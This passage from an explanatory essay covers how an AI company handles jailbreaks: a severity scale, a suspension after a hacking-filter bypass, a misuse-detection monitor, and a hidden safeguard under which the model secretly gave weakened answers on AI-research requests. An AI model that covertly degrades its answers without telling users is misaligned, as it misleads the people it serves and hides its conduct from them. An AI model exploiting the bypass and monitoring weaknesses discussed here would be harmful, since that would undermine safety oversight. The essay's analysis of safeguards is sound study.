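The first two axes describe how much harm a jailbreak could do, and the other two describe how soon that harm could happen. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to disrupt power grids, as soon as it confirms their severity. It has not set out similar rules for the lower levels. It is also creating a team to monitor important reporting channels around the clock, and has opened a program on HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks for hacking. Both could help repairs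 begin sooner, provided whoever finds the jailbreak reports it.

The same jailbreak can become less serious over time. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is only CJS-0.

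By the same reasoning, the Amazon technique would probably score zero or close to it, since other models could do everything in the report. The scale would then have given little reason to respond quickly to the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension. A zero for capability gain also ends the scoring, so reviewers might never consider how broadly a technique works. That is reasonable if they have already tried it on harder tasks, but risky if they have seen only a few easy examples. Because the scale compares a model with others, one company's poor safeguards could also lower the severity scores of jailbreaks at another.

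A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero on the discoverability axis, but the company can't be sure that nobody else has found it.

By September, Anthropic was using the scale in its release documents. The Fable 5.1 system card reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, whereas at Fable 5's launch Anthropic said that testers had found no universal jailbreak. The new claim allows for a jailbreak rated high, one level below critical, which could still be serious.

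### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Fable 5's limits on AI research worked differently from its other filters. When the system detected a request about developing advanced AI models, Fable 5 still answered, but made its answer less effective without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this policy in a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company could aim a hidden one more narrowly, without a wide safety margin, and release it quickly with very few false positives.

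Nathan Lambert, who develops open AI models, called it "appalling" to lose access without being told. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* also quotes his view that a model that secretly becomes less intelligent is "categorically misaligned." Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while limiting everyone else. Goldman reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

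The day after launch, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that these requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, as one would expect if a visible filter needs a wider margin. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert welcomed the quick change but thought it didn't fully restore trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

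The secrecy also caused practical problems. A researcher could take a deliberately weakened answer as evidence that an idea doesn't work, and someone comparing AI models could underestimate Fable 5. With a visible fallback, both at least know to use another tool.

### Repeated moves on large platforms

Social networks have dealt with this problem for much longer. Tao Stein, Erdong Chen and Karan Mangla described Facebook's defenses against spam and other abuse in *Facebook Immune System* (2011). At the time, the system made 25 billion checks a day. They divide the contest between the platform and its adversaries into a repeating cycle of four phases:

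1. **Attack.** The adversary acts freely because the platform hasn't noticed.
2. **Detection.** The platform has noticed but is still preparing a response, for example by training a classifier.
3. **Defense.** The response works, and the adversary hasn't yet adapted.
4. **Mutation.** The adversary changes the attack to get around the response.

The platform wants to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two. It can lengthen the defense phase by obscuring its response, so that adversaries take longer to realize that their attack has stopped working. A spammer who gets an error message for every blocked post can start rewriting immediately, but may waste days if the posts seem to go through and nobody sees them. If an adversary takes 10 hours to find a new attack and the platform takes 24 hours to repair the gap, the system is exposed 71% of the time. If the adversary also takes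 30 hours to notice the repair, that share falls to 38%.

Anthropic's hidden safeguards could have delayed adversaries in a similar way, but they applied to people doing legitimate work. Hiding a response is easier to justify when the platform has good evidence that an account belongs to a spammer. Even then, the platform will sometimes be wrong, and an honest user who doesn't know about the block can't appeal it.

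*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect misuse faster without deceiving anyone, using a monitor that Anthropic has run since June. After each answer, the system prompts Claude to assess the conversation for possible misuse and give it a priority for human review. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

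Even a 1% false-positive rate creates a lot of work. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, over 90% of flagged conversations would be harmless, so reviewers need the priority scores. The monitor runs only after Claude has answered, so it is more useful against someone who needs many answers than against someone who needs one. Anthropic has also used the monitor's findings to improve its other classifiers.

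### Breaks that nobody reports

The new monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed, so the company's earlier records understated how often people got past its safeguards. The new records probably do too, by an unknown amount. Zhang and colleagues measured the monitor against another classifier, so their figures don't count misuse that both missed.

Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5's business customers for 30 days so that it can investigate new jailbreaks, and then deletes it in almost all cases. A detection method developed in September therefore generally can't find misuse from June. Keeping the data longer would let the company find more past attacks, but would give customers less privacy.

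It is also hard to know what would have happened if Anthropic hadn't updated its hacking filter. The update may have prevented very little harm if other models could do everything in Amazon's report, or it may have prevented a serious attack if the technique could have done more, but a prevented attack would leave no record. A fall in hacking attempts after July 1 wouldn't settle the question, because attackers might have moved to another model during the suspension and stayed there.

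The Rajasthan trial could separate the effect of checkpoints from other changes because some police stations carried on as usual. A social network could give a new spam filter to a random half of its users first and compare the results. An AI company would find it much harder to justify leaving half its users on the old filter if it knew that someone could bypass that filter to get help with a cyberattack.
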